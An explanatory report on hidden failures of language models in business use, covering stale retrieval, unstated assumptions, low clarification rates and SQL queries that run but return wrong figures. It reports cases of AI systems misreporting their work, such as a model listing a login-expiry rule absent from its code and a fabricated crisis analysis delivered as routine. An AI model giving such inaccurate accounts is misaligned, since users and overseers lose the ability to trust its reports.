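# Hidden failures of language models in business use and how users detect them

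## What a hidden failure is and where it arises in a business system

A hidden failure is a wrong or improper output from a language model that gives no error signal and looks acceptable to whoever receives it. In a visible failure, the program crashes, an error message appears, or the model declines to answer. Businesses use language models to answer customers, query sales databases, draft documents and issue refunds. In any of these jobs, a person can receive a well-written paragraph containing a wrong fact and act on it, while the company's systems record a success.

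A language model is a program that takes text as input and generates a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that such models learn from very large collections of examples instead of hand-written instructions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever its output is wrong. By contrast, when a conventional program looks up a refund deadline, it either finds the record or does not, and a programmer has decided what happens in each case. A language model given stale, missing or garbled input usually still produces a continuation, which can read as smoothly as a correct one.

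### One customer question, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an electronics shop on 20 November: "I bought headphones on 3 October. Can I still send them back?" The shop used to allow 30 days for returns and now allows 60, so the correct answer is yes, until 2 December.

Before the question reaches the model, the shop's software adds the company's instructions in front of the question. These set the tone, list the topics to avoid, and might require every answer about returns to mention the original packaging. The model usually complies. Wu (2026), an independent researcher, ran an automated personal assistant and documented its breakdowns in *When Errors Become Narratives*, which describes instruction-following as "a distribution, not a contract". Wu's model had to return a fixed series of lines and occasionally left one out. The program that read those lines by position then misplaced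 every later item, and users received messages with a stray separator where the title belonged. In the shop, the model might occasionally leave the packaging out of an answer about returns, and the answer would still look complete.

Next comes retrieval, in which the software fetches company documents and adds them to the model's input. A common method turns the question and each stored passage into a list of numbers, treats each list as a direction in space, and selects the passages whose directions are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a policy scores almost identically before and after it changes from "30 days" to "60 days", so the search cannot distinguish the current version from the old one. *Stale-Document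 Poisoning* (2026) tested questions that a model answered correctly without documents, and found that adding an outdated document could make the answer wrong. This happened even when the prompt did not tell the model to follow the document, and more often when it did. Our customer may therefore read that the return period ended on 2 November.

When the model generates text from its assembled input, it can produce a fabrication, a statement that neither the sources nor the facts support. In one instructive case from Wu's collection, a malformed character cut a request short, a server returned an error, and a logging routine wrote the error message where the next program expected news items. Asked to find themes in those items, the model produced a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the chain worked as designed, and the assistant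 delivered the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The shop's model also needs the order record, but it cannot open a database by itself. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model emits a structured request containing a tool's name and some arguments, and the shop's code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools. A model that acts through tools over several steps is called an agent. A schema, which is a fixed list of fields and their types, keeps the requests in the right format, but it does not catch a wrong purchase date that is correctly formatted.

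*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026), also by an independent researcher, describes such a failure in a working system. A customer-profile service began to time out, and the software substituted old or default data that was in a valid format but lacked important fields. The eligibility rules ran on this data as if it were complete and approved some requests they should have refused. The logs recorded no failure. In another system, the first step picked a near-duplicate of the right client, and every later step correctly processed the wrong client's profile. Each step passed its own checks, and the error took several days to surface.

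The answer then returns to the customer, often through a gateway, which is software that passes messages between a company's application and one or more model providers. If the customer writes again, the software must send the earlier conversation with the new message, because the model has no other record of it. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, stress-tested a gateway that kept these histories in a shared store. Nearly all conversations kept their context when five ran at once, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at once. Fragments of one conversation had ended up in another, yet every request still returned the code for success.

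The last place a hidden failure can arise is the log, the company's record of what happened. In Wu's system, a weekly review job failed to get any text from the model, and a backup script filled the gap with leftover headings. The script's status file still recorded a successful model call, because the code wrote that entry whether or not the call had worked. The resulting review passed casual inspection for weeks, and anyone who checked the log instead would have seen a success.

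### Why the monitoring stays green

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, recommends watching four signals: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the machines are to full capacity. If a language model gives the wrong returns deadline, its answer takes about as long as a correct one, counts as one request and uses about as much computing power. It usually isn't counted as a failure either, because failure counts mostly rely on status codes. A web server returns code 200 when it has handled a request and a code in the 500s when it has broken down, regardless of whether the reply is true. A format check also misses the error, since it only tests whether the required fields are there and whether the date field contains a date.

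Engineers knew about this gap before language models. The same chapter counts a 200 response with the wrong content as an error, and adds that only end-to-end tests of the whole system can detect it. But a conventional website serves much the same page to everyone, so one test of the returns page covers thousands of visitors. A language model writes a new answer each time, so a test of one question is much weaker evidence about how it will answer the next.

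Monitoring targets can help cause a hidden failure. Pandey describes a decision system that had to respond within 100 to 150 milliseconds. Under heavy load, it met the limit by skipping some of its data and switching to a simpler model. Its response times and error rate still looked good while its decisions got worse.

Pandey and Singh classify failures by whether standard monitoring detects them. A "loud" failure produces a signal such as a server error, a crash or a timeout, while a "silent" one returns code 200 and passes every health check but fails at the task itself. They argue that loud failures get repaired within hours or days because an alert brings an engineer, while silent ones persist and rarely reach the bug reports that other engineers learn from. This explanation is convincing, but their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, which is far too few to show how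 common silent failures are. Its row for the behaviour of models themselves is empty because no public bug report met the inclusion criteria. Pandey and Singh read the empty row as a sign of how hard such failures are to document, which is plausible, but an empty row isn't enough to establish it.

Cloud engineering has more exact terms for this problem. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that many shared a feature they named differential observability. This means that a fault affects a system's users while the system's own detector reports that it is healthy. In their simplest example, the part of a server that handles requests has frozen, but another part keeps sending a regular "heartbeat" signal. The detector receives the heartbeat and registers the server as healthy, while the customer's request goes unanswered. In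 one type of Azure incident, virtual machines lost their outside network connection but kept sending heartbeats over an internal route that still worked, so repairs did not begin until a user complained.

Huang and colleagues set out four combinations of what the user experiences and what the detector reports:

| User's experience | Detector's report | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Healthy | No failure, or a minor fault with no effect yet |
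| Bad | Healthy | Gray failure: the user suffers and no repair starts |
| Good | Unhealthy | Early warning: repair can begin before users suffer |
| Bad | Unhealthy | Ordinary outage: repair starts soon |

A success code on a wrong answer works like the heartbeat, so the second row describes a customer who spots the mistake. The first row fits language models poorly because it assumes that somebody using a broken system will notice. When the headphone customer believes the 2 November deadline, neither the customer nor the detector detects the error, so by the table's criteria there is no failure. In the worst version of this, which Wu calls "fail-plausible", the system turns an internal error into a believable false output that falsely reassures the person who might have reported the problem.

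Wu's records cover eight weeks, in which the assistant had 22 documented incidents that stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output as an ordinary user eventually found about 70% of them, while 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks kept passing during most of them. These figures come from one system, and its own operators classified the incidents. The tests' poor results are also partly due to how incidents were counted, since a fault that a test caught early never became a silent incident. In a follow-up with 24 incidents, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) found that 16 had left no text for a user to read, for instance because a scheduled job had never run or a process had died. Wu's "silent failure" is thus a wider category than a hidden failure, which requires an output that somebody receives and accepts.

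### False, beside the point, or improperly reached

People often call all hidden failures "hallucinations", which obscures what a checker has to look for. The wrong returns deadline is a false statement that anyone can spot by comparing it with the current policy.

Suppose instead that the shop's assistant accurately explains how to claim for faulty headphones under the warranty. The answer would pass a fact-check, but the customer only wanted to know whether there was still time to change their mind. This kind of failure often comes from an implicit assumption, a choice that the request left open and the model made without stating it. Wu's follow-up scores this separately from factual support because of an incident in which a user asked about software architecture and received instructions for changing a Mac's disk permissions. An old system alert was still in the conversation history and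 caused the mistake.

A system can also reach a correct result improperly. If the shop's agent refunds the right amount to the right person but skips a required identity check, the run is a false pass, because the balance is correct but the company has broken its own procedure. The system's explanation may also be wrong. Pandey describes a risk-scoring system that flagged the right cases, but its explanations credited geography instead of the customer behaviour that had driven the scores. Engineers investigated the wrong feature, and the audit documents recorded a false cause. The error was discovered when someone altered the feature named in the explanation and the prediction barely changed. For regulated firms, Pandey considers a right decision with a wrong explanation more dangerous than the reverse. An auditor has to rely on the explanation, though a customer wrongly refused credit might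 rank the two differently.

### Why a low error rate still matters, and why few people complain

If the shop's assistant gives 50,000 answers a month and 99% of them are right, it gives 500 wrong answers a month, or about 16 a day.

Most customers leave no rating, so the shop may hear about fewer than the 500 mistakes it might expect. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) examined 70,450 support conversations at an online fundraising platform, of which customers had rated 5.55%. At a consumer-goods firm, the figure was 537 out of 8,880, or about 6% (*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, 2026). Software developers at Google rated even less. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) counted thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns in their conversations with a coding assistant.

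The ratings that do arrive are a skewed sample. Fortune (2025) reported that surveys attract furious and delighted customers but miss the large middle. In Qualtrics' *2026 global consumer experience trends revealed*, 30% of consumers told nobody about a bad experience and switched brands. Qualtrics sells customer-feedback software, so it has an interest in that finding, but it surveyed more than 20,000 people in 14 countries, according to its *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*. A transcript can also look unremarkable when an unhappy customer is polite. One customer in Potteiger's data wrote civilly about a refund that would not go through, thanked the agent, and then gave the lowest rating because the process was "too convoluted".

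All of these people knew they were unhappy, but a hidden failure often leaves the customer content. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. The number of bad ratings for wrong answers therefore equals the number of wrong answers, times the share that customers notice, times the share of those customers who leave a rating. If half of the shop's 500 misinformed customers notice, and they leave ratings as often as Potteiger's did, the shop receives about 14 bad ratings in a month of 50,000 answers. It would receive fewer if the wrong answers became more convincing, even if their number stayed the same.

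## Gaps in a request filled by unstated assumptions

Most of the failures described so far began with a fault, such as an outdated document or a service that timed out, but an unstated assumption can cause a hidden failure even when every component works. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to "write to customers whose contracts end next month". The assistant writes polite, accurate letters, but some go to people who renewed last week. The request did not say whether to leave those people out, and the assistant included them without stating that assumption.

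### What counts as an implicit assumption

The most exact definition comes from research on computer code that models write from short descriptions. Another researcher with a by now familiar surname, Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, calls a proposition an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

1. The request does not state it.
2. The output behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request but would produce a meaningfully different output.

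Two versions are "meaningfully different" if they would behave differently in at least one case that the request does not rule out. One of Wu's example prompts asks for a program that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o wrote seven lines of code that returned the positions of the two numbers instead of the numbers. The code also stopped at the first matching pair and returned an empty list if there was none. The prompt allowed all of this, but a colleague who expected the numbers would receive two plausible integers and might well use them.

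The manager's request leaves at least as much open:

| Words in the request | What the model might do | What would also fit |
|---|---|---|
| "customers" | Write one letter for each contract | Write one letter for each customer, covering all their contracts |
| "customers" | Address the person who signed | Address the person who now manages the account |
| "contracts end" | Use the original end date | Use the end date after any renewal |
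| "next month" | Take the next calendar month | Take the next 30 days |
| "write" | Invite the customer to renew | Give formal notice that the service will stop |
| "write" | Send the messages | Prepare drafts for approval |

The order in which the assistant drafts the letters is also a choice, but it fails the third condition if every customer gets the same letter regardless of the order. The choice about customers with several contracts does count, even if nobody on this month's list has more than one, because the assumption can remain in a monthly routine for a long time and do no harm until the first such customer appears.

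*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026), a study of written software requirements, defines a hidden assumption differently, as anything a competent designer would have to assume to build the system correctly but that the requirement doesn't state. For instance, "The system shall process user requests quickly" depends on an unstated time limit. This definition can be applied before any output exists, so it is useful for checking a request. This report uses Wu's definition because it concerns choices already made in a particular output, and so fits hidden failures better.

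### How often models ask

A person given the manager's request might ask what "end" means. Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether language models notice such gaps and whether they ask about them in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a public collection of factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable reading. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on which film version is meant. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate task, judged whether each one was ambiguous.

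Nine of the ten models identified between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when they judged the questions without supporting documents. When answering the same questions, the models rarely pointed out the ambiguity and typically answered more than 95% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, on about 5% of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-4.1 did so on 0.3%. The prompt in this task requested an answer, which may have made clarifying questions less likely.

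Models recognize ambiguity less reliably than Su and Cardie suggest when they conclude that models know about ambiguity but don't show it. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, applied the label to 68% of the ambiguous questions and 63% of the clear ones, so the label was almost useless for telling them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated them better, at 55% and 30%. A model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a request ambiguous would therefore often interrupt people whose requests were clear.

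Retrieval made the models even less likely to ask clarifying questions. With relevant Wikipedia passages in the input, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of clarifying questions halved, and GPT-4o's recognition of ambiguous questions fell from 80% to 62%. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages serve as a cue that the question is answerable. Company assistants often work from retrieved documents too. A contract policy in the model's input may make the manager's request look complete, although the policy can't show which customers the manager meant.

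These ten models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones still tend to answer before asking for clarification. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on factual questions from AmbigQA and on requests for database queries and charts. A simulated user had one reading of each request in mind and corrected the model when it assumed another. Only 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations about the factual questions, and 20% of those about charts, had no wrong assumptions or unnecessary questions.

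These rates look worse than a business should expect, because Dutta and colleagues gave every reading of a question its own conversation, however unusual the reading. Their 1,142 factual questions became 3,649 conversations, so a model that always guessed a single reading of each question would be right the first time in about 31% of them. Real users presumably want the common reading more often than the rare ones, so guessing would work better in practice, but it would still give the wrong answer to users who meant a rare one.

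Agents have more chances to ask questions, and how often they do so varies widely between models. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

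How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, which are programs that manage an agent's tools and the text it receives. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in about 27% of runs in one harness and about 9% to 11% in the others. A company therefore can't tell from the model alone how often its own assistant will ask.

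Checking an answer's sources may not reveal a wrong assumption. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the edited questions to agents that search the web and write cited reports. One question was about a drug that controls bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, an agent called DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score for covering the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the tests, the cited documents supported the agents' claims about as well as they had with the full questions.

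GPT-5.4, with the same tools, asked for clarification in less than 2% of runs when only the scope (details such as the period, place or population) was missing. Wen and colleagues examined 176 cases in which three junior researchers had added information to a question after an unsatisfactory answer. Scope was what the researchers most often left out, and 45% of the first versions lacked it. Su and Cardie's models mentioned scope much less often than people did when explaining why a question was ambiguous. Three researchers are a small sample, but the two results together suggest that a user should check the scope of a request first.

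### Why models answer instead of asking

Su and Cardie attribute this behaviour to training. Developers commonly train a model by rewarding responses that people rate as helpful. If raters prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, training makes direct answers more likely, even when the model could have identified the ambiguity.

This explanation is plausible, but Su and Cardie did not test it, as they trained no models and examined no ratings. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model on ratings that differ only in the scores they give to questions, then compare how often the copies respond with questions.

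Two studies indirectly support the idea that models fail to ask because of how they were trained. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They then trained a model with one reward for asking only when a query was ambiguous and another for questions whose answers made the correct response more likely. This model outperformed the strongest existing method on three sets of questions, despite being smaller. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained agent, which asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. These results show that training can produce models that ask, but not that earlier training caused models not to ask. Rewards also can't fully explain this behavior if the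 same models ask nearly three times as often in one harness as in the others.

### Getting a model to list its assumptions

If a model doesn't ask for clarification, a user can have it report the choices it made. Wu tested how complete such reports are, using 180 programming tasks with ambiguous prompts. The reference list for these tasks contains 676 implicit assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task, with at least two in each. Wu's prompt has the model first list every decision in the code that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each, and then put the list into a fixed format.

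Wu scores the lists with F1, a single number that is high only when precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of listed assumptions that are right, and recall is the share of the reference assumptions that the model found. The best result from open models came from combining two of them, which gave a precision of 0.810, a recall of 0.823, and an F1 of 0.816.

That score comes from a lenient measure, which counts a match whenever the model names the right kind of decision. If the code returns an empty list on failure, for example, the model can get credit for reporting a different choice about error handling. Under a stricter measure, which also requires the description to refer to the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66. The models often detected that the code contained a choice but described the wrong one, which is little help to a person trying to correct the code.

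The reference list may be incomplete because GPT-4o wrote it. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 assumptions listed for 30 of the tasks and kept 109, so the entries are mostly sound. But they judged only the assumptions on the list. If GPT-4o overlooked an assumption, missing it didn't lower any model's score, so the true recall may be lower than measured. For the same reason, the count of two or more assumptions per task is better read as a minimum.

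Some of the mistakes would be costly for a business. The models did worst on the rare assumptions about security and where data is stored. One model missed that a program kept its user records only in temporary memory, so they would be lost when the program stopped. In another case, the list included a rule that login tokens expire after an hour, which would have falsely reassured a reader, because the code contained no such rule.

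Singh and colleagues report a similar F1 of 0.79 for software requirements, against 0.46 for a method based on detecting vague words. Their corpus has 312 requirements and 847 assumptions. Their evidence is weaker than Wu's because the requirements are synthetic, a language model labelled them, and the automatic scoring counted partly overlapping wording as a match. Neither project tested letters, reports or customer messages, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well a list would work for such documents.

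The wording of the request for a list of assumptions seems to matter. In Wu's preliminary test on 30 tasks, simply asking a model for its assumptions gave an F1 of 0.41, while the two-step prompt gave 0.59. Asking the model what it would have asked the user before starting gave 0.37. Wu's explanation is that such questions concern what might matter, whereas a list made afterwards can point to decisions in the finished work.

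### Asking first or answering with assumptions listed

The usual objection to asking first is that constant questions make a tool unusable. Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity. Wrong assumptions on factual questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and the model repeated itself almost twice per conversation. Sometimes it asked for confirmation even though it had already worked out what the user meant. The simulated user answered patiently every time, but a busy employee might reply "just do it", leaving the model to guess.

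The objection is weaker for structured work. When the task was to draw a chart from a table, the same instruction cut wrong assumptions from 1.16 to 0.73 and lengthened the average conversation only from 1.8 to 2.3 turns. A table limits what a request can mean, so there is less to ask about. Dutta and colleagues also wrote a more selective prompt after reviewing 600 conversations for recurring mistakes. On factual questions, this prompt raised the share of clean conversations from 32% to 39%, and conversations averaged 2.1 turns. That is a real gain for a change of wording, but most conversations still contained a wrong assumption or a needless question.

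Asking also helps only if the model uses the answer well. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. To study such hidden goals, they gave models planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in which the person wanted more than the instructions said. None of the models asked a question without being told to, although the prompt did call for an immediate answer.

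The models then asked questions of another language model playing the person. Gemma 4 26B's share of fully correct answers rose from 13% to 42% on the block puzzles, but Qwen3.5 27B's share fell from 52% to 37% on puzzles about planetary rovers. After the exchange, both models more often added goals that the person did not have. The model playing the person sometimes gave false information, as real customers do, and this may explain part of the decline.

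Clarification generally helps an agent more when it comes early in a long task. Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at different points in a task. When the goal was unclear, explaining it within the first tenth of the work raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts from 40% to 78%. By 70% of the way through, an explanation made no difference. Information about which data to use stayed helpful until about the halfway point. In their example, an agent spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, which it could have found out by asking at step two.

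Answering with the assumptions listed avoids the delay, but the user has to read the list and act on it. Listing assumptions doesn't by itself improve the answer. Wen and colleagues found that, in three of four conditions, research agents that stated an assumption and carried on lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing missing. They suggest this was because the agents stated assumptions mainly where the user's meaning was hardest to guess. It seems less likely that stating the assumptions made the answers worse.

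The choice between asking questions first and listing assumptions with the result depends largely on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A draft letter with its assumptions listed underneath takes a minute to correct, so questions beforehand are mostly a nuisance. Once an agent has sent 400 letters, the list can only show what went wrong. It makes sense to ask first when the goal is unclear or the action is hard to reverse, and to list assumptions otherwise. Questions are also less of a burden when they come with suggested answers. HiddenLens offers three to five ranked options for each gap, such as "within 200 ms" for "quickly", and a person picks one, edits it or asks for a plainer version of the question.

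### A procedure for users

For a request like the manager's, the evidence supports a routine of five steps:

1. State what the model must not do, then the result you want, then the scope: which customers, which dates, which records.
2. Allow the model one or two questions before it starts, and only where the answer would change who is affected or what happens to them. Ask for options to choose from.
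3. Have it prepare a draft and take no action.
4. Ask for every decision in the draft that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each and the customers it would affect.
5. Correct the wrong choices, check the new draft, and add the corrections to the standing instructions for next time.

Prohibitions are the first thing to state in a request because agents seldom ask about them. When Huang and colleagues removed the rules from their tasks, agents completed about as many tasks as before, but only 5% of runs complied with the rules they hadn't been given. Huang and colleagues also estimated that full answers to every request for clarification would have raised success by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the rules were missing. A manager who wants to exclude customers in a legal dispute should say so rather than wait for the agent to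 ask.

The fourth step is the most useful but also the easiest to trust too much. Even under Wu's generous measure, the best open models missed about 18% of the reference assumptions, and the login example shows that a list can describe things the output doesn't do. It is worth comparing a few of the letters with the list, especially those to customers with renewals or several contracts. Running the same request several times can expose further assumptions if the drafts differ, but it won't expose those the model makes every time.

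The routine also can't supply information that both the manager and the model lack. If the company's database defines "contract end" in a way the manager has never seen, the model may use that field without listing it as a choice, and the manager has no reason to object. Someone who knows how the company records contracts has to check the result.

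## Database queries that run without error and return the wrong figure

A company's database follows many conventions that nobody has explained to the model, such as what "contract end" means. When a manager asks for a figure, the model has to guess these conventions as it writes the query, and a wrong guess usually still produces a number. In *AgentOnto*, Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call this a "silent semantic error", where the query runs successfully but its result has the wrong business meaning.

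### From a question to a query

Suppose a manager at a group of car dealers asks, "What was our service revenue last month?" Most company databases accept only queries in a formal language, usually SQL, for selecting, combining and adding up rows from tables. So the software sends the model the question along with the schema, a list of the tables and their columns. The model writes a query, the database runs it, and the model puts the result into a sentence. The database rejects a query with faulty grammar or a column that doesn't exist, but it can't check whether the query matches the manager's question.

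To write a query, the model has to make five choices that depend on what the business means by its data. It has to choose a formula for revenue, such as labour plus parts, and filters that determine which repairs count. It also has to decide whether a repair belongs to the month it began or the month it closed. It needs the right level of detail, which database engineers call the grain, because one table may have a row for each repair order and another a row for each line on the order. Finally, it has to join the tables by matching rows on a shared field, such as an order number.

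In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the schema of an invented dealer group and a manager's question about service revenue. The model's query used the right formula and the right month, and it ran without error. But the group counts only closed orders from retail customers, with posted lines, at active dealers, and the query left out all four conditions. It also covered every region, although the manager was only allowed to see the West. The model could not have worked out the revenue rule from the schema, which shows that an order has a status but not which statuses count as revenue.

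Joins can inflate a total even when every filter is right. If a shop sends a €90 order in two parcels, joining the orders to the parcels gives two rows, each carrying the full €90, and adding them up gives €180. The query can return correct totals until the first order ships in two parcels, so tests can miss the mistake. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Yi Ai, 2026) gives a case where a careless join and a careful one both returned the correct answer, 2, on the original test data. When the data contained an extra related row that should not have changed the answer, the careless join returned 3.

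### One hundred kettles, counted thirty times

Suppose a shop has 100 kettles in stock throughout November, and its software records the number every night. The table then has 30 rows for the month, each with the value 100. A manager asks how many kettles the shop had in stock in November, and the model might write either of these queries:

```sql
SELECT SUM(units) FROM daily_stock
WHERE product = 'kettle'
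  AND day BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30';

SELECT SUM(units) FROM daily_stock
WHERE product = 'kettle'
  AND day = '2026-11-30';
```

Both queries run without error. The first adds up all 30 records and returns 3,000, which is wrong. The second reads only the last record and returns the correct figure, 100.

Adding up daily counts of kettles in stock gives the wrong total, because kettles that stay unsold overnight are counted again the next day. The same sum would be right for kettles sold, since each sale happens once, but a column called "units" doesn't show which kind of number it holds. Banning sums on the stock column wouldn't work, because a company with several shops has to add their stock together for any single day.

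If the stock had fallen from 180 to 100 during the month, the manager might have wanted either the closing figure or the average. Choosing one without saying so would be an implicit assumption, but 3,000 is wrong in either case.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) found that models often made this mistake with a retailer's daily stock records and returned totals roughly 1,000 times too high. Anyone who knows the business would probably notice an error that large, but a missing filter that changes reported revenue by 4% is much harder to spot.

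### Which mistakes are most common

Pillai sorts the errors in business analytics into eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Schema | The query names a column that doesn't exist |
| Metric | The model invents a formula for "customer lifetime value", which the company has never defined |
| Join | The query links two tables in a way the company hasn't approved |
| Grain | The query counts the lines on repair orders as if each were an order |
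| Filter | Revenue from paying customers includes warranty work |
| Security | A regional manager receives figures for the whole country |
| Explanation | The answer blames a fall in revenue on staffing, without evidence |
| Cost | The query reads every record because it has no date limit |

A schema error is normally visible because the database rejects the query. A cost error wastes money but can still return the right figure. The other six types usually raise no error.

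The best count of how often each kind occurs comes from Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose *EntSQL* test has 1,066 questions built from one company's real queries and anonymised data. They assigned one main cause to each of 982 failures by one model, Qwen 3.6 Max. A wrong filter accounted for 54.6%. Another 14.4% had the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit, and 10.0% had the wrong aggregation, such as a wrong grouping or denominator. The remaining 21.1% included errors in joins, calculations and syntax, so some of these failures were visible.

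These categories overlap, since a query usually sets its reporting period with a filter. Still, wrong filters were also the most common error in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), which tested other models on other data. Of 288 queries with the wrong meaning, 129 had a wrong filter, 44 a wrong join and 31 a wrong aggregation. Exact percentages in this field may be unreliable, though. The paper's human audit estimated that 17.5% of the 508 test questions had a suspect reference query, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

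### Giving the model the company's definitions

A semantic layer is a set of a company's definitions of its metrics, tables and conventions, written as text or code. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a layer that maps business concepts to the physical database and limits which joins and filters a query may use. The simplest form is a document that the software adds to the model's input. For the kettles, one line would be enough: "Stock is a nightly count. Use the latest day in the period and never add up days."

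Rumiantsau and Fokeev measured how much such a document helps. Both work for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers, so they have an interest in the result. In April 2026 they had three models answer 100 questions about a sample retail database twice, once with the schema alone and once with the schema plus a document of definitions. They give the document's size as four kilobytes but its length as 8,969 characters, which would be nearer nine kilobytes. A language model graded the results against reference answers. One reference query was too heavy to run, which left 99 questions.

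| Model | Correct with schema alone | Correct with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

The definitions made far more difference than the choice of model, but they also introduced some errors. GPT-5.4 gained 27 correct answers with the document but lost four that it had got right without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 30 and lost eight.

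About a third of the answers stayed wrong. Many of the questions behind them needed long queries with several stages, or statistics that the document didn't define, such as percentiles and correlations. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect a fuller document to fix these errors, but they didn't test one. They also didn't count how many of the wrong answers were hidden. Some were easy to notice. For example, the sample data end in 2009, so queries that measured "last quarter" from the present date returned no rows.

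The gain is probably real, because the questions and models were the same in both conditions and the data are public, but it may differ in size at other companies. The analyst who wrote the document knew the database and had not seen the questions "in their final form", so earlier drafts of the questions may have influenced the document.

Liao and colleagues' results suggest that messier company data are much harder. With the question and schema alone, their best system, the coding agent Claude Code, answered 6.8% of questions correctly. Long business documents raised this to 15.9%, and short extracts chosen by experts raised it to 21.4%. They also had human experts write queries for 212 of the questions:

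| What they received | Claude Code correct | Human experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and schema | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Plus long documents | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Plus short extracts | 20.3% | 84.0% |

Even the experts got fewer than half right when they had to find the rules in long documents. When someone had already picked out the relevant rule, the experts could usually apply it, but the agent usually couldn't. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so the gap may now be smaller. A company with long manuals still has good reason to write short definitions for the metrics people ask about most.

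### Replacing wrong figures with refusals

A model can ignore a document of definitions included in its input, so some systems use fixed rules to check each query against the definitions before running it. In others, the model picks a metric and a breakdown from a menu, and an ordinary program writes the SQL. If the menu has no suitable metric, the user gets an error message or a refusal instead of a wrong figure.

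To score such systems fairly, a test has to give credit for refusing when no correct figure exists. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, proposes the Business Truth Rate:

Business Truth Rate = tasks handled as required ÷ all tasks

The system must return the right figure when the data can answer the question, and decline when it can't. If the company defines "revenue" in two ways, the system must ask which one the user means. It must also refuse forbidden requests, such as changing the records. A system that answers everything therefore loses marks on every question where it should have asked for clarification or declined.

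Lee tested four ordinary set-ups on 80 tasks about invented companies. Three of them scored between 0.275 and 0.300, and the weakest scored 0.100. Lee describes these systems as writing valid SQL, but between 13 and 23 of their 80 queries failed to run. The detailed results for the largest ordinary model, with 32 billion parameters, and for Lee's smaller rule-based agent separate the hidden failures from the visible ones:

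| Outcome in 80 tasks | Larger model, no rules | Smaller model with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right figure | 16 | 24 |
| Correctly asked, declined or refused | 8 | 19 |
| Wrong figure for an answerable question | 4 | 0 |
| Figure for a question it should have queried or declined | 29 | 13 |
| Query failed to run | 16 | 0 |
| Gave no figure for an answerable question | 4 | 16 |
| Gave no figure, but not the required response | 3 | 8 |

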